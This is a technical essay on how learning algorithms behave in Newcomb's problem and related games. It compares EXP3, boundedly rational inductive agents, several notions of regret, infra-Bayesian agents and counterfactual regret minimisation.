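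EXP3 is one of many procedures that favour acts that have had high payoffs. Psychologists call this general principle the *law of effect*. Edward Thorndike proposed in 1898, from observations of animals, that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur and responses followed by discomfort less likely. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, applies the principle to a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and concludes that the learner comes to follow EDT. He calls the result trivial to prove. The average payoff after an act approaches the expected payoff conditional on that act, so choosing the act with the highest average payoff means choosing as EDT does. He thinks the result is worth stating because people often find this description of EDT surprising, and because programmers can use it to predict how simple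 learning rules will behave. He adds that counterfactuals are untestable, so one may regard decision theories as untestable too.

The result depends on what the learner counts as an option. Against a policy-reading predictor, a learner that records payoffs for each act at a fixed probability p of one-boxing will find two-boxing slightly better. A learner that records payoffs for each value of p will find an average of 1000 for p = 1 and 1 for p = 0. Both learners favor the option with the better past payoffs, and both agree with EDT, since an agent that knows its own p learns nothing about the box from the act it draws.

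Another difficulty is that problems rarely repeat exactly, so the agent has to compare general policies, and its choice of when to try each policy can bias the comparison. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent picks one number from a set each round and receives that number as its payoff. One policy picks the largest number. A second picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and the largest number otherwise. Suppose the agent tries the first policy when the offers are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9. The first policy averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, although the first would have done at least as well in every round. For any deterministic schedule of tests, some sequence of problems biases the comparison in this way. Random testing removes the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that works without it.

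### Boundedly rational inductive agents

They require every policy to come with an advance estimate of how much it will earn, and they call an agent that handles these estimates properly a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA. Part of the motivation is computational. If one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and another pays 0.6, standard decision theory recommends working out the digit, which nobody can do. A BRIA is supposed to learn over many such choices that an unpredictable digit is worth 1/2.

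In each round the agent chooses an option, announces an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent did not take. Alongside the agent is a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for it. An agent is a BRIA if it meets two conditions:

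- *No overestimation.* The average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most zero in the limit.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, and the tests must justify the rejections. The hypothesis's record, meaning the sum of rewards minus promises over the tests, has to fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

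Neither condition is enough by itself. An agent could avoid overestimation by always estimating 0, but then every hypothesis with a positive promise would outbid it. It could avoid being outbid by always estimating 1, but it would then overestimate unless it earned 1. Together the conditions push the agent to earn as much as the best hypothesis that keeps its promises.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round:

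1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder decides the agent's act, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In round n, hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n × i²).

The allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. Hypotheses can lose only what they have received, so the agent's total overestimation never exceeds their combined allowance. After a million rounds, that allowance is about 24, or 0.000024 per round. If the agent rejects a hypothesis that promised more than the winning bid, that hypothesis must have had too little wealth to bid what it promised. Because its allowance keeps growing, its wealth can stay too low forever only if it loses that allowance in tests,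 as coverage requires.

Suppose two hypotheses bid in an auction, and the predictor reads the agent's act perfectly. Dividing the payoffs by 1001 puts them between 0 and 1. Hypothesis 1 recommends one-boxing and promises 0.999 (1000 before scaling). Hypothesis 2 recommends two-boxing and promises 1 (1001 before scaling). If Hypothesis 1 wins the first round, it can afford its full bid from then on, because it gets back what it pays. Hypothesis 2 must save its allowance until it can bid more than 0.999. It first wins in round 32, when the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, and the hypothesis loses nearly everything. It wins again at about rounds 1,660, 90,000 and 4.9 million, so the agent takes both boxes only three times in the first million rounds.

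### When a BRIA takes one box

The example is a case of a general theorem. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least a known amount whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the limit, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount. Its record can never be negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the guaranteed amount. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward in the limit is at least the average guaranteed amount.

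With a perfect act-reading predictor, one-boxing always pays 1000, so a BRIA earns an average of at least 1000. Two-boxing pays only 1, so the agent must take one box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that BRIAs learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem and generally agree with EDT.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the predictor can make mistakes. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, one-boxing guarantees a payoff of 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1. A second theorem covers options whose rewards are independent random draws with computable averages, and it shows that the agent earns at least those averages. One-boxing averages 900 here and two-boxing averages 101, so a BRIA still learns to take one box.

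The conclusion reverses when the predictor relies on the agent's history. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last act, and each round's description includes that act, a hypothesis can correctly predict that two-boxing yields exactly 1001 after one-boxing and exactly 1 after two-boxing. The first theorem then requires the agent to earn these amounts on average. One-boxing always earns 1 less, so the agent must learn to take both boxes. This agrees with EDT, which also recommends two-boxing to an agent that can infer the forecast from its own past.

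If the agent randomises, one-boxing keeps its guarantee when the predictor foresees the draw, but loses it when the predictor reads only the policy and fills the box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. In the second case, a BRIA cannot settle on any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1. If it did, two-boxing would give it independent draws averaging 1000p + 1, and the second theorem would require it to earn that much, but it would earn p less.

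Two-boxing, however, can satisfy the conditions. Suppose an agent estimates 1 in every round and takes both boxes except with probability 1/t in round t. It does not overestimate. Consider two hypotheses, one that promises 1 for two-boxing and one that promises 1000 for one-boxing. The first never outbids the agent. The agent tests the second infinitely often, because the sum of 1/t diverges, but the predictor also fills the box only with probability 1/t. The probability that the agent tests the second hypothesis in round t and finds the box full is therefore 1/t², and the sum of these probabilities is finite. All but finitely many tests find the box empty, so the conditions allow the agent to reject the second hypothesis.

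The reverse arrangement does not work. If the agent takes one box except with probability 1/t, nearly all of its random tests of two-boxing find the opaque box full. The payoffs in these tests bear out a hypothesis that promises 1000.5 for two-boxing, so the agent cannot justify rejecting it. To reject it, the agent would have to test two-boxing in rounds where it was certain to take both boxes, so that the predictor left the opaque box empty. The auction does this if its hypotheses are deterministic and it breaks ties by a fixed rule, because p is then always 0 or 1 and the predictor can tell from the policy which act the agent will take.

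The claim that BRIAs take one box holds for act-reading predictors and for agents that do not randomise. Against a policy-reading predictor, the outcome can depend on how the agent runs its tests.

The criterion also permits many outcomes when two BRIAs play each other. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure by a fixed act against a hostile opponent, some BRIAs converge arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, though other BRIAs may settle elsewhere, whereas regret learners must end up defecting. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reach cooperation by a different route. They criticise the law of effect as backward-looking, which works badly when the other players are also learning. Their agents predict their own acts together with their surroundings, so they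 can treat their own choices as evidence about what a similar agent will do. These agents also reason in accordance with EDT, and two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a criterion partly because no deterministic agent can avoid it in their *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. The agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program picks the sure 1/2. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, so it cannot both know everything relevant and choose the best option.

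A BRIA takes the sure 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. One hypothesis recommends this option with a promised payoff of 1/2, which the agent always receives when it follows the recommendation, so it must earn at least 1/2 a round on average. The other option pays 0 every time the agent takes it. The agent's regret stays at 1/2 a round, the same as that of an agent that always takes the other option and earns nothing.

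Regret can vanish if the agent has a source of randomness independent of the payoffs. Suppose it takes the sure 1/2 with probability s, and a separate random run of its program determines whether the risky option pays. The risky option is then worth s on average. At s = 1/2 the two options are equally good, so the agent has no expected regret and earns 1/2 on average. But its expected reward, s/2 + (1 − s)s, is highest at s = 3/4, where it earns 0.5625. There the agent has an expected regret of 0.1875, because the risky option is worth 0.75 and the agent takes it only a quarter of the time.

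Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently. To predict the random draw, an adversary would need the agent's source code and the exact state of the machine and of any random inputs, such as a video stream. They still object to a theory of rational choice that depends on independent randomness, since one can imagine agents without access to it. The objection is a matter of taste about how general a theory should be, and a designer whose agents have random number generators has little reason to share it.

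### Less regret and less reward

Their other objection applies even when the agent can randomise. They consider a policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes one box with probability p. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more than that. The agent collects the extra p/4 with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

With the payoffs held fixed, always taking both boxes would have earned 1/4 + p/2 + p/4. Subtracting the agent's reward leaves a regret of p/4 − p(1 − p)/4 = p²/4.

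| Probability of one-boxing | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The slope of the reward is 3/4 − p/2, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. Regret rises with p as well, so the policy with the least regret is also the policy with the least reward. Dividing the best act's payoff by the agent's, instead of subtracting, gives the *competitive ratio*. This ratio is 1 at p = 0 and rises to 4/3 at p = 1, so minimising it also leads to two-boxing.

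A two-boxer can reply that p stands for two different probabilities in these formulas, the probability of one-boxing that the predictor has read and the probability with which the agent now one-boxes. Write f for the first and keep p for the second. The reward is then 1/4 + f/2 + (1 − p)f/4, which rises with f and falls with p. If the boxes were prepared for a certain one-boxer (f = 1), taking one box gives a reward of 0.75 and taking both gives 1. The advantage of a high p comes entirely from the better boxes that the predictor prepares, and regret leaves this out because it compares acts with the boxes held fixed.

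The reply is correct about what regret measures, but the predictor makes f equal to p, so no agent with a fixed policy ever collects the 1. Someone who chooses which learner to build before the predictor reads it can influence f. Even according to CDT, that person should prefer p = 1, so low regret is a poor goal for them.

An agent that knows how the forecast depends on its policy can also compare policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It considers a set of possible models of the world and picks the policy with the best worst case. In their Newcomb experiment it knew the payoffs, 10 and 1, and the predictor's accuracy α, so there was nothing to learn. The predictor forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the agent's probability of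 one-boxing. This equals p when α = 1 and 1/2 when α = 1/2. The agent's expected payoff rises with p if 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, so one-boxing is optimal above an accuracy of 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. With boxes of 1000 and 1 the threshold would be 0.5005, the same as for EXP3 against an act-reading predictor. Against this policy-reading predictor, EXP3 would eventually take both boxes at any accuracy, because its estimates compare acts within a round and not policies.

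## Policy regret and predictors that respond to the agent's conduct

External regret compares a learner with an alternative that faces the same boxes. But if the predictor bases its forecasts on the learner's past acts, the learner would have faced different boxes had it acted differently. Policy regret accounts for this. It is what the learner would have earned by taking the best single act in every round, with the predictor responding to that act throughout, minus what the learner actually earned.

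### The definition and the case for it

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the payoff in round t depend on everything the learner has done so far. If the learner has taken acts a₁ to aₜ, call this payoff uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). Then:

- External regret = max over b of Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).
- Policy regret = max over b of Σₜ uₜ(b, …, b) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

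External regret and policy regret count the learner's actual earnings in the same way, but they differ in how they calculate what an alternative act b would have earned. External regret replaces only the current round's act with b and leaves the history as it was, while policy regret also replaces every earlier act with b. The two are equal if the opponent ignores the learner's past acts. If the learner randomises, both use expected values.

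Arora, Dekel and Tewari had two objections to external regret against an opponent that responds to the learner. First, its benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the learner takes different acts but the opponent still responds to the original ones. Second, a learner can lower its regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after a certain act the opponent always makes every option as bad as possible. A learner that keeps repeating this act has almost no external regret, since any other act would have done just as badly in each round.

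Two-boxing resembles this example if the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last act. Each time the agent takes both boxes, it lowers the payoff of each act in the next round by 1000, and its external regret stays at zero.

### A predictor that remembers m rounds

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent took one box in each of the last m rounds, and it assumes one-boxing for rounds before the game began. An agent that always takes one box then earns 1000T over T rounds. An agent that always takes both earns 1001 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or T + 1000 in total. Its policy regret is 999T − 1000, which is about 999 a round when T is large.

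With m = 1, each time the learner takes one box, it gives up 1, and the predictor fills the box in the next round. If the learner takes one box in K of the T rounds, its external regret is K, as before, and its policy regret is about 999(T − K).

| Play against a predictor with m = 1 | Average payoff | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1000 | 1 | 0 |
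| Always both boxes | about 1 | 0 | about 999 |
| Alternating | about 500.5 | 0.5 | about 499.5 |
| Hedge with h = 1000, a million rounds | about 257 | about 0.26 | about 743 |

A learner that mixes its acts earns much less when the predictor has a longer memory. With m = 10, the same version of Hedge earns only about 0.82 a round, less than constant two-boxing earns, because it gives up the smaller prize in a quarter of the rounds but rarely takes one box ten times in a row.

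Policy regret can be slightly negative, because its benchmark never changes acts. An agent that takes one box in every round except the last earns 1000T + 1 and has a policy regret of −1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also consider benchmarks that may switch acts a fixed number of times. If we allow one switch, the benchmark follows the same sequence of acts as this agent, whose regret is then zero.

### Learning in blocks

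EXP3 alone will not discover that one-boxing fills later boxes. When it finds a full box, it credits the act it has just taken, although the act of the previous round filled the box. Arora, Dekel and Tewari solve this problem by making the learner repeat itself:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds.
2. At the start of each block, get an act from EXP3 and take it in all τ rounds.
3. At the end of the block, give EXP3 the average payoff of the block, as if the block had been a single round.

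For two acts and a million rounds, the recommended block length is about 47. With m = 1, a block of one-boxing averages 1000 per round if the previous block was also one-boxing, and about 979 if it was not, because the opaque box is then empty in the first round. A block of two-boxing averages about 22 after a block of one-boxing, because the opaque box is then full in the first round, and 1 otherwise. The block averages that EXP3 receives therefore favor one-boxing by about 978, whatever the previous block was.

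The general guarantee assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and an algorithm whose ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J). With blocks longer than m, its policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by the block length. The second covers the start of each block, when the opponent still remembers earlier acts. After m rounds, its memory contains only the current act, so it responds as if the learner had always taken that act. At most m rounds in each block can therefore differ from the benchmark. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

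Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm has fewer chances to learn. EXP3's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which makes the best block length proportional to T^(1/3). With N acts, the policy regret is then at most about (m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). In a million rounds of Newcomb's problem with m = 1, the bound is about 43 a round, so the learner earns at least about 957 a round on average. With m = 10, it earns at least about 765.

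The learner doesn't need to know m, but the guarantee fails if m is as large as the block length. A learner that knows m can ignore the first m payoffs of each block and choose a better block length. In one application, this reduces the dependence on m from linear to cube-root.

The T^(2/3) rate is worse than the √T rate of ordinary regret, and in 2012 nobody knew whether it could be improved. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a later lower bound of order T^(2/3), so no algorithm can achieve a better rate in general under bandit feedback.

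### A predictor that never forgives

No method guarantees sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the predictor fills the box until the agent first takes both boxes, then leaves it empty in every later round. A learner that takes both boxes in the first round with probability p then has an expected policy regret of about 999p a round, even if it takes only one box in every later round.

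A learner can avoid this by taking one box with certainty in every round. But it might face a predictor with the opposite rule, which leaves the box empty forever after the first one-boxing. Against that predictor, constant two-boxing earns 1001 a round, while a learner that began with one box can earn at most 1 in each later round. The learner cannot tell from the first round which predictor it faces. If it chooses its first act by coin toss and then repeats that act, it loses about 500 a round in expectation against either predictor.

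Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove the general result in the same way. For any learner, they take an act that it chooses in the first round with positive probability p, and construct an opponent who punishes the learner in every later round if it chose that act in the first. Policy regret is then at least proportional to pT, while ordinary regret is zero because nothing the learner does after the first round affects its losses.

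They also describe an opponent that defeats EXP3 by computing its probabilities. In each round, the opponent sets the loss from each act equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 then lowers the probability of whichever act it was most likely to choose and ends up choosing all acts with equal probability, so with two acts it loses 1/2 per round. A player that always takes the same act loses almost nothing per round in the long run, because the opponent's copy of EXP3 learns to avoid that act, which makes the loss from it tiny.

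### When external and policy regret conflict

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, even though the policy benchmark seems more demanding. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues state a theorem that, against some opponents with a short memory, every sequence of acts with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

In their example, an act pays 1/2 if it matches both of the previous two acts, 1 if those two were the same and it differs from them, and 0 if those two differed from each other. A player that always repeats one act earns 1/2 a round, but with the history held fixed, the other act would have paid 1 every time. The example does not quite establish the theorem, because a player that switches acts every two rounds has neither kind of regret. It earns 1 and 0 alternately, which averages 1/2, the same as always repeating one act. With its history held fixed, neither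 act used throughout would have averaged more than 3/8.

Newcomb's problem with m = 1 proves the point without this gap. External regret is K and policy regret is about 999(T − K), so a learner cannot make both small.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, since players with low external regret then also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if replacing the opponent's last m acts changes its probabilities so little that the total change over the run grows more slowly than T. EXP3 and Hedge meet this condition for m well below √T.

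This result depends on a different definition of policy regret, in which the benchmark replaces only the learner's last m acts. Suppose a predictor runs Hedge and has watched an agent take both boxes for 10,000 rounds. If we replace the last ten acts with one-boxing, the predictor's forecast hardly changes and the opaque box is still empty, so two-boxing has no policy regret by this definition. But if the agent had one-boxed from the start, the predictor would have learned to fill the opaque box. The two kinds of regret agree here because the definition leaves out the slow, cumulative influence that an agent has on a predictor that learns.

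### A predictor that learns

Suppose the predictor earns 1 for each correct forecast and 0 for each wrong one, and uses a no-regret algorithm. If the agent also minimises external regret, it learns to take both boxes, the predictor learns to leave the opaque box empty, and the agent ends up earning 1 per round. The agent can do much better by sticking to a policy and letting the predictor adapt to it.

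Game theorists call a player in this position the first mover. A player's *Stackelberg value* is the most it can earn by publicly committing to a policy, possibly a randomised one, when the other player then responds optimally. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) describes Deng and colleagues' (2019) result that a player facing any no-regret learner can secure at least this value per round, in the long run, by repeating a fixed policy.

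In Newcomb's problem, the best policy against a predictor that maximizes its accuracy is to take one box slightly more than half the time. The predictor then always forecasts one-boxing and fills the box every round, although it is right only about half the time. The agent collects 1000 every round and the extra 1 in almost half of them, so it earns nearly 1000.5 a round, compared with 1000 for constant one-boxing. Against a policy-reading predictor, the same policy would earn only about 500.5.

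The first mover therefore needs to know what the predictor is trying to achieve. If the predictor's loss from wrongly filling the box is nine times its loss from wrongly leaving it empty, the agent has to take one box at least 90% of the time and earns about 1000.1. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that tries to hide its payoffs from its opponent while keeping its regret within a budget.

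Deng and colleagues found that a player can sometimes earn far more than the Stackelberg value by changing its policy over time against a learner that favours the acts with the best totals so far, as Hedge does. A learner with no swap regret prevents this. Conversely, Mansour and colleagues proved that if a learner has swap regret R on some sequence, there is a game in which its opponent can gain R/2 more than the Stackelberg value allows. The distinction between external and swap regret makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has only two forecasts to choose from. If its average external regret vanishes, its average swap regret vanishes too, and no agent can then average more than 1000.5 in the long run.

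### Repeated Policy Regret

The benchmark in policy regret is a single act repeated forever. In many games, the best way to play is to respond to what the other player does. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, therefore compare strategies, meaning rules that turn the history so far into probabilities for the next act. Let J(σ, ρ) be the learner's expected total when it follows strategy σ and the opponent follows ρ. Then

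Repeated Policy Regret = max over σ′ of J(σ′, ρ) − J(σ, ρ).

The opponent keeps the same rule ρ, but its acts change with the history that σ′ produces. Both players' strategies may also change from round to round.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. If both play tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last act, they cooperate throughout. Each then has an external regret of 0.4 a round, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 1. Their Repeated Policy Regret is only 0.4 over the whole game, because a defection gains 0.4 at once but provokes one in return, so it is worthwhile only in the last round. Similarly, the best strategy against the predictor with m = 1 is to take both boxes in the last round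 only, so constant one-boxing has a total regret of 1.

Low regret against such a strong benchmark is impossible without restrictions. A benchmark that can change freely each round amounts to perfect hindsight, which no learner can match. Liu and colleagues show that holding the benchmark to one strategy is not enough, because a strategy that depends on the whole history can use its length to identify the round and prescribe the best act for it.

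The opponent's memory must also be imperfect, and limiting the number of rounds it remembers is not enough, because an opponent that sees only the last round can use its own acts to store information. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem leaves the box empty if the agent took both boxes in the last round or if the box was empty in the last round. After the agent takes both boxes once, the box is empty in every later round, even though the predictor looks back only one round. This does not contradict the guarantee for learning in blocks, because that guarantee assumes a limit on how far back the agent's own acts can affect the payoffs, and there is no such limit here.

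Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially. For some γ below 1, if two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any act after one history must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other. This excludes any predictor that is certain to fill the box after one history and certain to leave it empty after another.

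One of their algorithms limits the regret from changing the strategy in one round at a time. In a two-player game, its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. A predictor that meets this condition can raise its probability of filling the box by at most 1/15, for example from 7/15 for a constant two-boxer to 8/15 for a constant one-boxer. This increase adds about 67 to the expected payoff per round, so one-boxing still earns more than two-boxing, but the predictor is far less accurate than the one in Newcomb's problem.

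Another algorithm allows more accurate predictors. It treats the recent history as the state of a Markov game, where the current state and the players' acts determine what happens next. The opponent has to change its strategy slowly and give every act some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, the predictor can be 95% accurate. A third algorithm needs a procedure that solves difficult optimisation problems exactly or nearly exactly, which may be computationally infeasible.

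Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm for single-round changes in Stag Hunt, where two players earn 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt a hare. A player who hunts a stag alone gets 0.1. Both players used the algorithm for 100,000 iterations in each of 10,000 runs with random starting strategies. They report that the algorithm made the players settle on the stag more often.

### Responses to the current policy

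The predictors considered so far respond to earlier play. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies opponents that respond to the learner's last m policies, including the current one. With m = 1, this covers the policy-reading predictor. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, evaluated against the responses it would have produced. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 1 + 999p on average, so its policy regret is 999(1 − p) per round.

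Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and proves a matching lower bound. The algorithm builds a statistical model of the world and the opponent, then follows the policy that looks best under an optimistic version of the model. It drops the policy as soon as the data contradict that version, and otherwise keeps each policy for up to twice as long as the previous one. The algorithm therefore changes policy rarely, so the opponent's memory of old policies adds only a log T term to the regret.

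The result requires the opponent's response to vary smoothly with the policy. A predictor that fills the box with probability p satisfies this condition. Nozick's predictor does not, because it leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, so it responds very differently to an agent that always one-boxes than to an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999.

### The infra-Bayesian experiments

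Aryal and colleagues tested a worst-case rule on Newcomb's problem. The rule is designed for cases where learning is unsafe. They call an agent that follows it *infra-Bayesian* because it does not assign probabilities to all of its possible models.

In the Newcomb experiment, the agent already knew the rules, so it had only one model and its worst-case payoff was the expected payoff under that model. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected payoff is 9 for constant one-boxing and 2 for constant two-boxing, so two-boxing has a policy regret of 7 per round. At 0.55, where the best policy switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, every policy has an expected payoff of 5.5. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent's earnings matched the optimum at every accuracy tested.

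The worst-case rule made a difference in two other experiments, both with two slot machines. In one, the first machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round. The agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 instead of 0.3. It would have done so even if the first machine had paid more for a long time, because an adversary could have been luring the agent to that machine.

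In the other experiment, one machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the better machine also had a chance of costing the agent 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did, some with the wrong probability. The table shows results for the Bayesian agent that always chose the machine with the higher expected payoff.

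| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong about the danger but hurt when the world was usually safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The slot machines did not respond to the agent's policy, so none of the experiments tests whether an agent can learn how a predictor responds. Caution would not solve the problem of the two unforgiving predictors either. If the agent is certain to begin with a particular act, it earns only about 1 a round in the worst case, so the best it can do is choose its first act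 by tossing a coin.

### Causal influence and the forecast of the present act

Measured by policy regret, constant two-boxing loses 999 a round, which one-boxers may welcome. But if the predictor uses the agent's history, a causal theorist agrees that this loss is real, and a follower of CDT who cares enough about later rounds also takes one box.

How much she has to care about future rounds depends on the length of the predictor's memory. Suppose she values each round at δ times the round before it, and the opaque box is now empty because she has been taking both boxes. If she switches to constant one-boxing, she gives up 1 a round for m rounds before the box is full again. Switching is better than continuing to two-box if δ^m exceeds 1/1000. With m = 1, δ only has to be above 0.001, while with m = 10, it must be above about 0.5.

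An EDT agent with the same preferences and the same knowledge of the predictor's rule would make the same choices in every round, including the last, when both agents take both boxes. Policy regret in this game therefore gives no reason to prefer either theory.

The complaint that a learner can lower the payoffs credited to its competitors also depends on causation. When the predictor relies on the agent's past choices, two-boxing causes later boxes to be empty, which lowers the payoff credited to one-boxing. In the original problem, causal decision theorists deny that the agent's choice affects what is in the box.

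Policy regret supports one-boxing in the original problem only if the forecast of the present act changes with that act. The formula allows this, because the payoff uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) depends on the current act as well as earlier ones, but it does not settle what the agent would have found in the opaque box by taking only that box. Against a perfect act-reading predictor, the two-boxer's regret is 999 if the box would have been full and zero if it would still have been empty. External and policy regret are equal in both cases, because earlier acts play no part.

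*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) describes one-boxers and two-boxers as both rational but working from opposite assumptions. One-boxers assume that the forecast would have been different if the choice had been different, and two-boxers assume that it would have been the same. A definition of regret that builds in the one-boxers' assumption therefore cannot be used as evidence for it.

When a predictor reads the agent's policy, its forecast depends on that policy. Pruss (2010) separates two claims about a two-boxer called Tamara. If she had been disposed to take one box in cases like this, she would have earned far more. If she had taken one box this time, with the forecast unchanged, she would have earned less. Policy regret with the current policy in the benchmark, as Arora defines it, measures the loss described in the first claim. Causal theorists can accept that figure as what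 Tamara's disposition cost her and still hold that, with the boxes already in front of her, she was right to take both.

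## Counterfactual regret in game trees

External regret holds the predictor's behaviour fixed when it evaluates an alternative, while policy regret lets the predictor respond. Drawing Newcomb's problem as a game tree makes this choice explicit, because the tree must specify when the predictor moves and what its move depends on. The usual measure for such trees is *counterfactual regret*, the regret at a single decision point. A two-boxer has zero counterfactual regret if the predictor is a separate player who moves first, and a one-boxer has zero if the predictor simulates an agent that can't tell the simulation from the real choice.

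### The regret at one decision point

A game tree starts from one node and branches at every move, whether by a player or by chance. Each path ends in a payoff. Players often don't know where they are in the tree. A poker player knows her own cards and the bets so far, but can't distinguish nodes that differ only in her opponent's cards. These nodes form an *information set*, and she must choose with the same probabilities at every node in it.

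A strategy for the whole tree specifies what to do at every information set, so the number of strategies grows exponentially, and running Hedge over all of them soon becomes impractical. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed that a player can instead learn at each information set separately.

For a node h, let r(h) be the probability that chance and the other players' moves lead to h, assuming that the player herself does whatever is needed to get there. Let U(σ, h) be her expected payoff from h onward if everyone follows the strategies σ. The counterfactual value of an information set I, adding over its nodes, is

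v(σ, I) = Σₕ r(h) × U(σ, h).

Over T rounds, her average regret for not taking act a at I is

R(I, a) = (1/T) × Σₜ [v(σₜ with a at I, I) − v(σₜ, I)].

An example shows why the weight r(h) leaves out the player's own moves. Suppose an agent can leave with 10, or stay and choose between an empty box and a box with 100. Its strategy is to leave, and to take the empty box if it stays. The best strategy earns 100, so the agent's overall regret is 90. The agent has no regret at the first decision, because staying would have led to the empty box. If we weighted the second decision by the agent's actual chance of reaching it, the regret there would also be zero, despite the overall regret of 90. When the weight leaves out the agent's own moves, the second decision has a regret of 100.

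The two local regrets add up to 100, which is more than the overall regret of 90. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, in general, a player's average overall regret, meaning external regret with whole strategies as the alternatives, is at most the sum of her positive local regrets. A player who drives the regret at every information set to zero therefore has no overall regret.

The theorem requires *perfect recall*, which means players never forget what they knew or did earlier. All the nodes in an information set then follow the same earlier acts by the player, so her past behaviour can't change their relative probabilities.

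To reduce the local regrets, Zinkevich and colleagues use *regret matching*. At each information set, the player chooses each act with probability proportional to its positive regret so far, or uniformly at random if no act has positive regret. The average overall regret is then at most ΔN√(A/T), where Δ is the payoff range, N is the number of information sets, and A is the largest number of acts at any of them.

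They tested this method, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas Hold'em with about 1.65 trillion game states. The program played two billion rounds against itself in under 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, even the best possible opponent would win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 0.75.

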